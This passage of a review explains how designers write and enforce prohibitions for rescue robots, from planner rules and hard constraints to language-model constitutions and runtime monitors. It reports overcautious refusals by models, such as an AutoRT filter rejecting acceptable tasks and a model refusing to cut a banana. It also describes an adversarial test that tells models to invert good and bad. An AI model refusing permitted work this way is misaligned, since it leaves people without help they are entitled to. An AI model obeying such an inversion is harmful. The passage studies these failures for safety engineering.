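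Stopping is often safe for a ground robot in a corridor, but two spacecraft close together keep moving after their motors shut down. An abort, which a person would carry out here, can therefore be a dreaded action itself. Another interviewee didn't want operators "grabbing the stick and going haywire and burning all of the propellant". The same person had kept humans involved in a different system that didn't need them, so that astronauts on a long mission would have something to do and feel part of it.

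Only one of the five had worked as a spacecraft operator. The others were mostly engineers who had moved into management, so much of this is managers' view of operators. One of them called the reluctance to accept autonomy "a perception problem, not a technology one". Operators might describe it differently, and Smith and colleagues recommend asking them.

Mioch, Aldewereld and Neerincx held three focus groups for *Empirical Investigation of Values Affected by AI Systems for Fire Services* (2024). The 11 participants, who included firefighters, dispatchers and incident commanders, discussed AI systems in general rather than robots. They worried that they would come to depend on the technology and be much less able to work when it failed. They also worried about losing control of decisions, and about advice that left too little room for experience and context. They named no way in which AI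 would improve their ability to decide and act for themselves.

Operators have a practical reason to worry about depending on robots, since robots do fail at disasters and someone then has to take over. Human help also had measurable value in the Brisbane search trials. But operators want control for reasons besides results. An incident commander may well object to a robot that acts without approval even when its decision proves right, and would then condemn the action as well as dread it.

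### One action from each setting

The table compares one action from each of five kinds of work. Only the ban on touching casualties is a written rule. The others come from workshops, interviews and the record of past losses, and the last two columns involve some judgement.

| Setting and action | Who forbids or fears it | Can anyone undo it? | Can the robot tell that it is about to do it? |
|---|---|---|---|
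| Collapsed building: running into a person it hasn't recognised | Harbers and colleagues, from their work with firefighters, as Battistuzzi and colleagues summarise it | Not if the injury is serious | It can't tell that the obstacle is a person, but it may sense that something is there |
| Fire: making a decision that belongs to the incident commander | Fire-service staff in the focus groups of Mioch and colleagues, who feared this of AI in general | Sometimes, if the commander notices early enough | Yes, if somebody has specified which decisions need approval |
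| Casualty assessment: touching a casualty | DARPA, in the rules of its Triage Challenge | Not if the contact makes an injury worse | Usually, if its sensors have picked out the whole body |
| Nuclear repair: snagging or snapping its own cable | Crews have good reason to fear it: *Japan's Robots* recounts how Quince No. 1 went missing at Fukushima after its cable snapped | Only if a person or another robot can reach it | Only if it keeps track of the cable as well as its own body |
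| Satellite servicing: using up its propellant | An interviewee of Smith and colleagues, who feared that a human pilot would do it | Only by refuelling | Yes, by comparing the planned manoeuvre with what is left in the tank |

A robot's ability to foresee a bad action has little to do with how bad the action is. It can calculate its fuel consumption quite well, but it can't avoid a person it mistakes for a heap of clothes. A designer can work around this by forbidding something the robot can detect. The Idaho robots stopped short of every obstacle they sensed, without needing to identify it. However, a robot forbidden to touch anything will move slowly through rubble.

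The table omits some obvious disasters that operators surely dread. A robot might bring down more of a building, ignite leaking gas, report a living person as dead, break down in the only passage into a reactor, or shatter a satellite into orbiting debris. The safety concerns in the review by Battistuzzi and colleagues are mostly malfunctions, collisions and drone crashes, and Smith and colleagues don't mention debris in their account of their interviews. People may have thought these dangers too obvious to mention.

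These actions differ a good deal in how much warning a robot could get. A gas sensor can raise the alarm before the robot enters a room, and the robot at Garden Grove was already sampling the air. The load on a buried beam is much harder to measure from outside. A false report of death is even harder to anticipate, because a robot that had detected signs of life wouldn't have made the report. At most, its software can detect that the evidence is weak, perhaps because dust has covered the camera or the radar reading is poor, and leave the judgement to a medic.

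A false report of death can be corrected only while somebody is still willing to check. Medics who divide up the victims from a map, as the two in RoboScout's rehearsal did, have good reason to go to the red pins first. A living person wrongly marked with a black pin, which means dead, might wait a long time, so the error does more damage when people trust the map.

### How designers draw up the list

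A common method is value-sensitive design, in which engineers ask what matters to the people a technology will affect and build the answers into it. Mioch and colleagues used this method in a series of sessions. In the first, three incident commanders each listed everyone who would use an imagined AI system, be affected by it or have a stake in its success. They worked alone for five minutes to avoid influencing each other, then compared lists and picked the most important groups. Next they used sticky notes to list the good and bad effects on each group, and discussed them. An expert sorted the effects into a grid of groups and values, such as privacy and physical well-being, and the commanders checked the result.

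The three commanders had worked on innovation projects and already knew what AI could do. Most members of the later groups didn't know this, so the researchers gave them a short introduction to the technology and two scenarios. In one, a large storage tank was on fire and the crew wore sensors that tracked their stress and position. In the other, a tanker carrying hazardous material had hit a tree in a town. Each scenario had a second version that gave the AI more freedom, to draw out objections.

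People find it easier to object to something they can picture, so the scenarios help, but they also influence the answers. Most of the effects that participants named fell on firefighters, incident commanders and dispatchers, and Mioch and colleagues note that these groups featured in the scenarios and were mostly the ones taking part. Participants also listed citizens among those affected, but no citizens took part. A list of prohibitions drawn from such sessions is likely to cover the crew's concerns well but the victims' less well, and it may leave out hazards that the scenarios didn't contain.

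Experienced crews may also struggle to put their objections into words. Universiteit Leiden (2025) summarises a commentary by van Manen, Smits and Fosch-Villaronga, who argue that firefighters rely heavily on intuition, teamwork and awareness of their surroundings, and that a badly integrated robot could disrupt all three. A firefighter may know at once that a robot has parked in the wrong place without having thought of a rule about parking. Watching crews train with a robot would reveal such objections better than a discussion.

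Simulation can reveal patterns that individuals overlook. In a companion paper also called *Fair navigation planning*, Brandão (2020) suggests simulating a planned system and taking the results to workshops with users, developers and members of the public. Participants could then see, for example, that a route favours students and say whether they mind, which is easier than anticipating the problem from a general principle of fairness.

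Amigoni and Schiaffonati, whose paper is one of the six reviewed by Battistuzzi and colleagues, would go further and treat early deployments as experiments. They propose to introduce robots gradually, observe them and change the design as problems appear. This should work well for common problems, such as a robot startling victims or getting in the medics' way. But a few dozen deployments are unlikely to include a gas explosion or a second collapse, and learning about those hazards through deployment would be dangerous. Designers have to add them to the list themselves, with help from people who know the building, the plant or the spacecraft.

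## How can a prohibition be written so that a robot can follow it?

Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics*, imagine a construction robot that is ordered to fill a pothole. It fills the hole but leaves a steamroller, lumps of tar and an oil slick in the middle of a busy highway. The robot has carried out its order, but nobody told it to keep the road usable, because a human road mender would have known to do that.

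The title of Weld and Etzioni's paper, "The First Law of Robotics", comes from Isaac Asimov, whose fictional robots obey three laws. Under the first, a robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. A planner, the software that works out a robot's sequence of actions, can't apply such a law until somebody defines harm in terms it can check. Weld and Etzioni proposed two instructions that a designer can attach to any statement about the world, such as "the gas main is intact". They didn't try to define harm in general.

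### Leave it alone or put it back

The stricter of the two instructions is dont-disturb(C), where C is a statement. If C is true of something when the robot starts work, it must still be true after every step. Under restore(C), the robot may make C false along the way as long as C is true again at the end. It doesn't have to restore C if the task itself requires C to be false.

The starting state of the world is W₀, the state after step j is Wⱼ, and the final state is Wₙ. C usually covers many objects, and Cθ is C applied to one of them, such as a particular gas main. G is the goal, ¬ means "not", and ⊨ means "guarantees the truth of".

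- dont-disturb(C): for every θ and every step j from 1 to n, if W₀ ⊨ Cθ, then Wⱼ ⊨ Cθ.
- restore(C): for every θ, if W₀ ⊨ Cθ, then Wₙ ⊨ Cθ or G ⊨ ¬Cθ.

A robot that can't do its task without breaking a dont-disturb rule has to leave the task undone. If a restore rule conflicts with the task, the task takes priority, because Weld and Etzioni thought a direct order should outrank a general wish for tidiness.

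Both instructions are defined relative to conditions at the start of the job. The robot isn't responsible for a main that somebody else broke, and it needn't clear away rubbish that was already there. This also means that dont-disturb rules can't contradict each other. Even if a designer protects both "the valve is open" and "the valve is closed", the robot can obey by leaving every valve as it found it.

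### Mending the pothole without breaking the gas main

Suppose the designer puts "the gas main is intact" under dont-disturb and "the lane is clear" under restore. The planner builds its plan one action at a time, and before it adds an action, it compares each of the action's effects with each dont-disturb rule. In this case, the action is digging out the broken asphalt, which will rupture the main if the bucket goes deeper than half a metre. Weld and Etzioni give the planner four ways to deal with such a threat.

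The robot can *disavow* the threat if the bad effect was already true at the start. If a lorry ruptured the main yesterday, the rule no longer protects the main and the robot may dig. This makes sense for a file that somebody has already deleted, but much less for a leaking pipe, because digging could make the leak far worse. To prevent that, a designer would have to protect a different condition, such as "the leak is no bigger than this".

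If the effect occurs only under some condition, the planner can *confront* the threat by adding a goal of keeping that condition false. Here it would keep the bucket above half a metre.

The planner can *evade* the threat only if the rule includes an alternative. The rule "the gas main is intact" has none, but "the gas main is intact or the gas is off" lets the robot dig after closing a valve upstream. Weld and Etzioni give the example of a program that may delete a file only after copying it to tape.

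If none of this works, the planner must *refuse* the action and look for another method, such as packing the hole from above without digging. If there is no other method, the robot must leave the hole unfilled.

Once the planner has a safe plan, it goes through the plan again and adds cleanup goals. Parking the steamroller in the road makes "the lane is clear" false, so the planner adds a goal of driving it away. It also adds a goal of cleaning up the spilled oil. If the order had been to close the lane with barriers, the order would take priority over clearing the lane. If some of the tar won't come off, the planner drops that goal and moves on to the next.

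Weld and Etzioni point out a weakness in this procedure. The planner ignores tidiness when it chooses a method, so it may pick one that leaves a permanent mess even though a cleaner method was available. They found that this didn't happen in the cases they studied, partly because most actions on a computer or in a kitchen are easy to reverse. Many actions in a damaged building are hard to reverse. If a robot pulls out the wrong beam and the ceiling falls, it can't undo the damage, so anything irreversible belongs under dont-disturb.

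Neither instruction suits a resource that the job has to use up, such as a servicing spacecraft's propellant. Weld and Etzioni suggest a third, min-consume, for using as little as possible. They didn't develop it, because finding the plan that uses the least may require examining every possible plan.

### What fails at a disaster site

The method depends on three assumptions that Weld and Etzioni state: the robot knows everything relevant about the initial state, nothing changes except through the robot's own actions, and each action has exactly the effects listed in its description.

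After an earthquake, the gas company's map may no longer show where the main is, and the robot's planner has no instructions for a main whose condition is unknown. If the designer treats such mains as intact, the robot may have to avoid half the street. If the designer ignores them, a rule protecting gas mains covers only the pipes that somebody has already checked.

People, fire and aftershocks change the site while the robot works. In Weld and Etzioni's static world, a robot can always obey its dont-disturb rules by doing nothing, but on a burning floor, standing still may be the most dangerous choice. A plan that was safe when the robot computed it can become unsafe before the robot reaches the second step.

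The most serious problem with writing rules this way is that it assumes an action's effects are certain. A rule can forbid digging that is certain to break the main, but if digging has a one in a hundred chance of breaking it, the designer has to decide whether that risk is acceptable.

### Charging for harm or limiting it

A designer can handle such risks with a penalty or a hard constraint. A penalty counts against a bad action, but a large enough gain can outweigh it. A hard constraint is a limit that applies no matter how much the robot would gain by breaking it.

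For example, a search robot could cross a cracked slab or take a longer way round. The designer scores the time saved by crossing at 30 units, and there is a 2% risk that the slab collapses. If the penalty for a collapse is 1,000 units, the expected penalty for crossing is 2% of 1,000, or 20 units. This is less than 30, so the robot crosses. If a hard constraint instead forbids any crossing with more than a 1% risk of collapse, the robot goes round.

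The designer could keep the robot off this slab by raising the penalty above 1,500, but a large enough reward would still lead it onto another. The table shows how the two methods differ when the numbers change.

| Value of the shortcut | Risk of collapse | Expected penalty | With a penalty of 1,000 | With a 1% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 2% | 20 | Cross | Go round |
| 30 | 4% | 40 | Go round | Go round |
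| 300 | 25% | 250 | Cross | Go round |
| 5 | 0.9% | 9 | Go round | Cross |

The third row illustrates the usual argument for a hard constraint. If the robot has detected knocking beyond the slab, getting there might score so highly that the robot would accept a one-in-four chance of bringing the floor down on anyone below. An incident commander might accept that risk too, but would want to make the decision personally.

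The last row shows the opposite fault. With only a limit, the robot ignores any risk below it, so it runs a 0.9% risk to save a few seconds. Combining the methods makes sense, with a penalty to discourage small risks and a limit to rule out large ones. The limit should also cover the whole mission, since small risks add up.

Both methods need someone to supply the 2% probability, and nobody can judge a cracked slab that precisely from above. In *Safe and Robust Robot Behavior Planning via Constraint Programming*, Vermaelen and Holvoet (2023) avoid probabilities because, they argue, mishaps are too rare for anyone to estimate their frequency well. They extended a planner called Tumato so that each action has one intended outcome and a list of unwanted ones. The planner assumes the intended outcome when working out how to reach its goal, but it permits an action only if every listed outcome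 is safe.

This amounts to a risk limit of zero for the mishaps on the list, and it can leave a robot with no permitted move. Vermaelen and Holvoet illustrate the problem with a five-by-five grid whose outer squares are dangerous, for example because of a staircase. When the robot moves right, it may also drift one square up or down. It can safely move towards the centre from the middle row, but it can't move right from the top row of the safe area because it might drift into a dangerous square. In many squares the robot has no permitted move, so the planner finds no complete plan unless the designer assumes that the robot will never end up in those squares.

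A prohibition that allows zero risk of a violation would keep a robot out of a damaged building, where any floor might give way. Weld and Etzioni's dont-disturb rules also allow zero risk, and they are workable only because nothing in the world they model happens by chance.

A limit of zero works for condemned actions that the robot's own software controls, such as sending pictures to a television station. For dreaded actions, someone has to choose a limit above zero and justify it.

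### Rules about order and time

Many prohibitions concern the order of events. A robot may enter the boiler room, but only after its gas sensor has given a safe reading. Engineers often write such rules in linear temporal logic, which adds words like "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. Three examples for a search robot would be:

- Always: if the gas reading is high, the cutting tool is off.
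- The robot stays out of the boiler room until the gas reading is low.
- Eventually, the robot is back at the entrance.

Weld and Etzioni's instructions can be written in this language. Dont-disturb(C) becomes "if C is true at the start, C is always true", and restore(C) becomes a condition on the final state. They considered using temporal logic but rejected it because proving each action harmless before the robot took it would have needed too much computation. Methods have improved since 1994, and Vermaelen and Holvoet note that software can now translate parts of the logic into a finite state machine, a chart of what the robot does in each situation.

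The word "eventually" can mislead designers because it sets no deadline. A robot that found a casualty an hour ago and still hasn't reported it has not broken the rule "eventually, report every casualty", because it might yet do so. The basic logic covers the order of events but not the time between them, so a rule with a deadline in seconds needs an extended version of the logic. Few lawyers or firefighters can read the formulas, which is a problem if they are supposed to check that the rules express what they asked for.

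### Rules with "unless"

SLEEC (social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural) rules are an attempt to solve both problems. A rule has the form "when this happens, then do that, unless something else is true", and it can include deadlines. In *Specification, validation and verification of social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements*, Getir Yaman, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) developed a language for such rules with lawyers, ethicists, sociologists and psychologists. Their software translates each rule into a mathematical notation in which an event called "tock" marks each passing second. A computer can then check the rules against each other and against a model of the robot.

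Their main example is a firefighting drone, which looks for a fire in a warehouse with a thermal camera, reports its position and sprays water until the fire brigade arrives. The designer first lists what the drone can sense and do, such as "camera starts", "person nearby", "sound alarm" and "go home". The rules may use only these terms. In slightly simplified wording, they are:

1. When the camera starts and a person is nearby, sound the alarm.
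2. When the camera starts and a person is nearby, sound the alarm within 2 seconds.
3. When the alarm sounds, do not go home within 5 minutes.
4. When the camera starts, sound the alarm, unless a person is nearby, in which case go home, unless the temperature is above 35 °C.

The alarm in Rules 1 and 2 warns people that the drone is filming them. A longer version of Rule 2 adds "otherwise go home", in case the loudspeaker is broken. Only Rule 3 is a prohibition in the strict sense. It keeps the drone away from the operators at its base while the alarm is sounding. In this language, a ban on an action must have a time limit so that the rule doesn't disable the action permanently. A designer who wants a permanent ban must express it another way.

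Rule 4 takes a different view of the alarm, treating it as antisocial to sound one near a person. But temperatures above 35 °C suggest a fire, which outweighs the worry about filming bystanders, so the drone may then use its camera freely. There are four cases:

| Person nearby? | Above 35 °C? | What the drone must do when its camera starts |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | Sound the alarm |
| Yes | No | Go home |
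| Yes | Yes | Nothing |
| No | Yes | Unclear in plain English: nothing if the last "unless" applies to the whole rule, sound the alarm if it applies only to going home |

The ambiguity in the last row may matter little for a drone, but it could matter a great deal elsewhere. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues, 2026) settles it by convention: the last "unless" clause whose condition is true takes priority. One of the paper's rules governs a robot that leads patients through exercises. By default, the robot shows the next exercise. Three "unless" clauses follow, in this order: if the patient has done too few repetitions, the robot encourages them; if it has already encouraged them, it asks how they are; and if they have a physical problem, it stops and alerts a nurse. Under the convention, the robot should alert a nurse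 whenever the patient has a physical problem. But De Sanctis and colleagues also write that the robot checks for physical problems only after it has encouraged the patient, which seems to follow the other reading. They would handle severe problems outside these rules.

*Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026) replaces "unless" with a chain of "if, then, else" to remove the ambiguity. Getir Yaman and colleagues had considered that form, but their lawyers and ethicists strongly preferred "unless" because it made rules with several exceptions easier to read. A practical compromise would be to let the experts write "unless" and then show them a table of every case, like the one above, before anybody loads the rule onto a robot.

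The table also exposes a more serious fault in Rule 4, which uses air temperature as a sign of fire when the designer meant to test for fire itself. On a hot summer afternoon, the drone could film bystanders without any warning although nothing was burning. On a winter night, it might be hovering in cold air some distance from a real fire and have to leave if a person walked by. This case has already come up in GSSI Robotics' *Firefighter Scenario*, a demonstration from an Italian research institute that turns the rules into a working program and runs it. With the camera starting, a person nearby and an air temperature of 10 °C, the program follows the rule correctly and orders the drone home.

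Translating a rule into code can also change its meaning. Rule 3 forbids the drone from going home for five minutes after the alarm. The program by GSSI Robotics turns this into an instruction to go home after five minutes, which would make the drone abandon a fire it was supposed to control. The change did no harm because the main program leaves the rule switched off, partly because it conflicts with another rule about low batteries. But the mistake is easy to make, since the two versions differ by only a few words.

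### Rules in ordinary language

Since large language models became able to control robots, designers have also been able to write rules in plain English. The best-known early set is the "robot constitution" in Google DeepMind's *AutoRT* (Ahn, Dwibedi and colleagues, 2024). The paper describes seven months in which 53 robots practised handling objects in four office buildings. A language model read a description of what each robot saw, proposed tasks such as picking up a sponge, and then reviewed its own proposals. It received the constitution both when proposing tasks and when reviewing them.

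The constitution begins with Asimov's laws, but changes them in two ways. It drops the duty not to let people come to harm "through inaction", because these robots could do little to help anyone. Weld and Etzioni had foreseen that a robot with this duty might turn down useful work and spend all its time looking for dangers to prevent. Ahn and colleagues also put the robot's own protection above obedience, because people were more likely to endanger the robots with their requests than the robots were to endanger people.

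Under the more specific rules, the robot "shall not attempt tasks involving humans, animals or living things", and it must not touch sharp or electrical objects or lift anything heavier than a book. In one test, the model refused to move a fire extinguisher to a safety cabinet because the extinguisher was too heavy. That is reasonable for a one-armed office robot, but a rescue robot with the same constitution could not approach a casualty, cut a cable or shift a brick. Its purpose is to prevent harm, so it would also need the duty to do so, which Ahn and colleagues removed.

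The rules helped, but the model didn't apply them reliably. Of the 259 tasks it proposed in 64 scenes, people judged 31 to be unsafe or impossible. The review step rejected 17 of these, but it also rejected 28 acceptable tasks. The 14 unsafe or impossible tasks that it missed were all for a human operator to perform by remote control, and the operators turned them down.

Ahn and colleagues also filled five scenes with toy animals, sharp objects and people. When the model proposed tasks without the constitution, 9 out of 50 were safe. With the constitution in both steps, 25 of the 30 tasks that passed the review were safe. They acknowledge that putting a rule in a prompt doesn't guarantee that the model will follow it. They kept a person within sight of every robot outside barricaded areas, removed hazardous objects beforehand and made the robots stop when the force on a joint got too high.

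### How well do models judge safety?

Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, built a test called ASIMOV to measure how well a model recognises bad instructions and whether a constitution helps. They took pictures from robots and people doing everyday tasks, had one model suggest a hazard, such as a chainsaw on the table, and had another add it to the picture. A model then wrote good and bad instructions for the scene. Other questions came from injury reports from about 100 American hospitals and from moral dilemmas, some from science fiction. The test set contains 2,273 instructions, and people labelled 1,140 of them as desirable or not.

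A model that sees the constitution has to decide whether an instruction violates it. Its score is the share of answers that match the human labels, so guessing would give about 50%. The researchers also ran an adversarial version, in which they told the model to treat good as bad and bad as good, but still to obey its constitution. These are some of the results for Gemini 1.5 Pro:

| Constitution | Length in characters | Normal | Adversarial |
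|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83.6% | 33.6% |
| Asimov's three laws | 370 | 85.1% | 65.1% |
| The three laws after ten rounds of automatic amendment | 1,101 | 81.5% | 54.0% |
| A rule about what a good person would think, amended once | 929 | 88.8% | 61.3% |
| 32 rules generated from science fiction, amended twice | 12,545 | 85.8% | 78.9% |
| 128 rules generated from images, amended ten times | 297,982 | 87.7% | 80.9% |

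The last constitution is as long as a short novel and has the best average, 84.3%. In normal use, though, it beats having no constitution by only about four percentage points. That comparison is uneven, because the model without a constitution had to answer a vaguer question, whether the instruction was undesirable. The appeal to a good person did slightly better than the long constitution.

Long constitutions were more useful when the model's own values were unreliable. Sermanet and colleagues explain this with the rule "do not exit the fenced area", which a model can apply without any idea of right and wrong, whereas "do what a good person would do" is useless to a model that has good and bad reversed. A designer who doesn't fully trust the model should therefore write specific rules. But a human reviewer can't check 300,000 characters of rules, and a robot needs extra time to process them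 before it acts. The 12,545-character version is 24 times shorter and scores two points lower on average.

In automatic amendment, a model invents a situation in which a rule gives a bad result, adds an exception, and repeats this several times. For instance, a robot following Asimov's first law might refuse to perform life-saving surgery because cutting a patient is an injury. The process improved many of the generated constitutions, and one constitution's average rose from 68.7% to 80.6% after five rounds. But it made Asimov's laws worse, lowering their average from 75.1% to 67.7% after ten rounds. Exceptions that look sensible individually may still make the whole set of rules vaguer.

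Models can also apply a sound rule too literally. In a live demonstration, one model would not allow a banana to be cut with a knife because its constitution required it to protect fragile items. A rescue robot with the same rule might refuse to break a window.

Those results come from an old model. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, September 2025) introduced a harder test, ASIMOV-2.0, and reported results for GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1. When the models read about a situation, they picked the most likely injury correctly 92.3% of the time on average. They were worse at judging how an action would affect the danger, with a top score of 74%. When they had to recognise risks in short videos, accuracy fell by 27% for Claude and by 40% for GPT-5. The video scores are more relevant to a robot at a disaster, which has to rely on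 its cameras.

The models did worst at applying stated limits to what they saw. In a typical case, the robot could lift 10 kg with one arm and 20 kg with two, and the model had to point to the things in a picture that the robot could safely lift. Across 164 pictures, the models in the test broke the rule between 38.6% and 75% of the time. Many of the errors concerned what a particular gripper could hold. Jindal and colleagues reduced them by training a model to reason through the robot's limits before answering, and it outperformed all the others. That suggests a gap in training more than a permanent weakness, and newer models may well have narrowed it.

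*Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) introduces ASIMOV-Agentic, the latest version of ASIMOV, released on 30 July 2026. It tests whether a model refuses unsafe commands to the robot's body, recognises impossible tasks and asks for human help when unsure. Parada calls the new reasoning model Google DeepMind's safest so far for robots but gives no scores. The company is more cautious about relying on such models. Its robots are meant to stop when somebody comes near, but its *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* warns that this "is not a guaranteed safety-rated system".

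All these tests have limits as evidence about rescue robots. *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of safety in AI-controlled robots, notes that a single action can immediately change the risks around a robot, which a fixed set of questions doesn't capture. For example, lifting one beam may make it dangerous to lift the next. A good score on ASIMOV-Agentic also doesn't determine what a particular robot may do at a particular site, according to *ARC* (2026), so somebody still has to tell the robot such things as which doors it may open.

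### Harms nobody listed

Every method so far works best on harms that somebody thought of. Weld and Etzioni's planner can miss an unforeseen harm because the designer may have written no rule against it, or because the description of the action may leave it out. For example, if a rule forbids cracking walls but the description of "break up concrete" doesn't mention vibration, the planner will find no conflict and the wall will crack.

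Software can help find gaps in a list of rules. *LEGOS-SLEEC* (2025) presents a tool that takes a set of SLEEC rules and a concern, such as the drone filming somebody without warning, and looks for a way the robot could obey every rule and still cause it. The tool also looks for rules so strict that the robot can't do something it ought to do. For both checks, a person has to name the concern first.

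A broad rule such as "Leave every valve as you found it" protects even valves that nobody knew were there, as long as the robot recognises them as valves. A rule in ordinary language can be broader still. "Avoid actions that could cause harm" covers dangers its author never imagined, and a language model may have learned that sparks ignite gas even if no rule mentions it. But models apply broad rules unreliably, and the ASIMOV material comes mostly from homes, offices and hospital injury reports, so it is weak evidence of how well a model would recognise dangers in a flooded reactor building. Sermanet and colleagues accept that their constitutions will never cover every case, and they don't recommend using a constitution by itself.

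A designer can also list the permitted actions and forbid everything else. DARPA's triage contest took this approach to touching by forbidding robots to touch anything, so nobody had to list the ways in which touching a casualty or a piece of rubble might go wrong. This works well for a robot that needs only a few actions, such as a drone that only takes pictures. It is much harder for repair, where the damage determines what the robot has to handle. A nuclear operator could permit the robot to turn three named valves and require approval for anything else, but each request takes up an operator's time.

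Language models are probably most useful here as an extra check that could block actions the written rules allow, but never permit actions the rules forbid. A mistake by the model could then stop the robot unnecessarily, but it couldn't cancel a prohibition. Unnecessary stops can still do harm, because a search robot that rejected safe routes as often as AutoRT's filter rejected acceptable tasks would reach some casualties late.

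## How is a robot kept to its prohibitions while it works?

A language model may fail to follow a rule in its prompt, as the AutoRT tests showed, and a conventional planner can contain errors too. Engineers therefore rarely rely on the planner alone to keep a robot within its rules. Usually, the planner proposes an action, and a separate, simpler program called a runtime monitor checks it before the motors carry it out. If the action fails the check, the robot switches to a fallback, such as stopping, hovering or backing away.

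This helps because checking an action is often much easier than choosing one. To choose a route through a wrecked office, software has to interpret camera images, estimate what lies behind a cupboard and compare doorways. A large neural network may do this well most of the time, but nobody can predict its output in every room. Checking whether the next metre of floor is clear takes a little arithmetic, and the program that does it is short enough for an engineer to read in full. A team can also install a better planner without rewriting the monitor.

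*Silent Failures in Physical AI* (Or, 2026) lists five decisions such a monitor can make: authorise an action, modify it, block it, start a fallback or pass the matter to a person. Suppose the planner proposes to drive through a doorway at full speed. The monitor might cut the speed because the doorway is narrow, or call the operator because the room beyond is off limits. The paper stresses that the planner's confidence is not evidence of safety, since a model can be just as confident when its picture of the room is wrong. The paper is a survey of other people's work by the chief executive of a company called STATE16, so it is better evidence of how engineers think about monitors than of how well monitors perform.

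### Leaving room to stop

The most basic check on movement is whether the robot could still stop in time. Or gives the distance it needs as:

stopping distance = speed × delay + speed² / (2 × braking) + margin

The delay is the time the robot takes to sense a hazard and react. Braking is how quickly it can slow down, and the margin is extra distance.

For example, a tracked robot might drive down a corridor at 1.5 m/s, with a delay of 0.2 seconds, braking of 1.5 m/s² and a margin of 0.2 m. It travels 0.3 m before the brakes take hold and another 0.75 m while braking, so with the margin it needs 1.25 m. If its sensors reliably show only 1.0 m of free floor, the monitor has to reject that speed. Instead of stopping the robot, the monitor can reduce its speed to about 1.28 m/s, the highest speed at which it can stop within 1.0 m, including the margin.

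To be reliable, the monitor must allow for sensor error. If the range sensor reads 1.3 m but could be wrong by 0.3 m, the monitor should assume a distance of 1.0 m. Or extends this to everything the robot measures, so that a cautious monitor authorises an action only if it would be safe in every situation that fits the sensor readings. In thick smoke, so many situations fit the readings that the robot may hardly be able to move.

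The other numbers depend on the site as well. The table shows how the same robot's limits change.

| Conditions | Distance needed at 1.5 m/s | Top speed with 1.0 m of clearance |
|---|---|---|
| Firm floor, 0.2 s delay | 1.25 m | 1.28 m/s |
| Firm floor, delay of 0.4 s because the computer is busy | 1.55 m | 1.06 m/s |
| Loose gravel that halves the braking, 0.2 s delay | 2.00 m | 0.96 m/s |
| Loose gravel, 0.4 s delay | 2.30 m | 0.84 m/s |

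A monitor set up on a workshop floor would therefore let the robot drive much too fast over rubble. The formula also assumes that the obstacle is stationary. This robot takes 1.2 seconds to stop, and a person walking towards it at 1 m/s covers 1.2 m in that time, so the robot would need 2.45 m of clearance rather than 1.25 m.

The stopping test gives a yes or a no. Engineers who want a limit that tightens gradually often use a control barrier function. They first define a quantity h, calculated from the robot's state s, that is zero or more whenever the robot is safe. The monitor then permits only actions a that satisfy

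ḣ(s, a) + α(h(s)) ≥ 0

where ḣ is the rate at which h would change under that action. The designer chooses the function α, which is zero when h is zero and rises with h. In words, h may shrink, but the smaller it gets, the more slowly it must shrink, and at zero it may not shrink at all. A robot that starts in the safe region therefore stays there, as long as the model of its motion is right.

For a robot approaching a wall, h could be the distance to the wall minus the 0.2 m margin. If α multiplies h by 1 per second, the robot may approach at up to 0.8 m/s when it is a metre away, and at up to 0.3 m/s when it is half a metre away. If the planner commands 1.5 m/s straight ahead at a distance of one metre, the monitor substitutes the nearest command that satisfies the inequality, which is 0.8 m/s. Movement along the wall doesn't change h, so the monitor doesn't alter it. Much of the method's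 appeal is that the planner keeps control of every movement that satisfies the inequality.

The designer still has to choose α to suit the brakes. With a factor of 2 instead of 1, the robot could approach at 1.6 m/s from a metre away, but to keep satisfying the inequality it would then have to brake at 3.2 m/s², more than twice what it can manage. According to Or, the inequality also can't show whether the robot's estimate of its own position is right, or whether the site's rules allow it to be there. Writing h is also much harder for a ceiling that might come down than for a wall.

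### A drone among moving obstacles

*SANDO* (Kondo, Tordesillas and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner developed at MIT for drones flying among obstacles that move unpredictably. The drone needs no prior map and doesn't need to know where the obstacles are heading, only an upper limit on how fast they can move. The planner enforces the prohibition on collisions itself, without a separate monitor, by treating it as a hard constraint that every path it outputs must satisfy.

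New Atlas' *MIT's drone brain neutralizes hazards in disaster zones* describes the method as a sphere around each obstacle that grows the further ahead the software plans. The software mostly uses boxes instead, which suit its calculations better. Suppose an obstacle moves at no more than 0.6 m/s and the software plans in half-second steps. It extends the obstacle on every side by 0.3 m for the first step, 0.6 m for the second, and 1.5 m for the fifth. It also adds the drone's size and an allowance for sensing errors. For each step, it then builds a corridor of connected regions that none of the enlarged obstacles touch, and requires the drone's whole path during that step to lie inside the corridor. It treats space the sensors haven't yet covered as occupied and extends the edges of that space in the same way, because something could come out of it.

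Growing the obstacles step by step keeps much more space open than giving them their full final size from the start. In the most crowded course that Kondo and colleagues simulated, the drone completed all 10 flights with gradual growth, but only 3 of 10 when every obstacle was full size throughout.

SANDO also uses penalties, though only to choose a rough route before it builds the corridor. A "heat map" penalizes routes that pass near obstacles but doesn't forbid them. Kondo and colleagues chose this approach because, if the route search banned the whole area that an obstacle might reach, the obstacle could move and leave the drone inside a banned area, with no permitted route from its position. Vermaelen and Holvoet's grid had a similar problem, with many squares from which the robot had no permitted move. In SANDO, the penalty steers the drone away from such positions early, and the hard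 constraint still limits which paths it may fly.

The simulated courses were 100 m long and contained 50, 100 or 200 obstacles, about 65% of them moving. Each planner flew each course ten times. The table gives the share of flights that reached the goal without a collision.

| Planner | 50 obstacles | 100 obstacles | 200 obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| SANDO, told where the obstacles are | 100% | 100% | 100% |
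| EGO-Swarm2, which uses penalties, told where the obstacles are and where they will go | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| FAPP, which uses penalties, told the obstacles' positions and speeds | 80% | 80% | 50% |
| I-MPC, which enforces limits only at separate moments, at its best setting for each course | 90% | 70% | 40% |
| SANDO with only a simulated camera, at its best setting | 80% | 60% | 40% |

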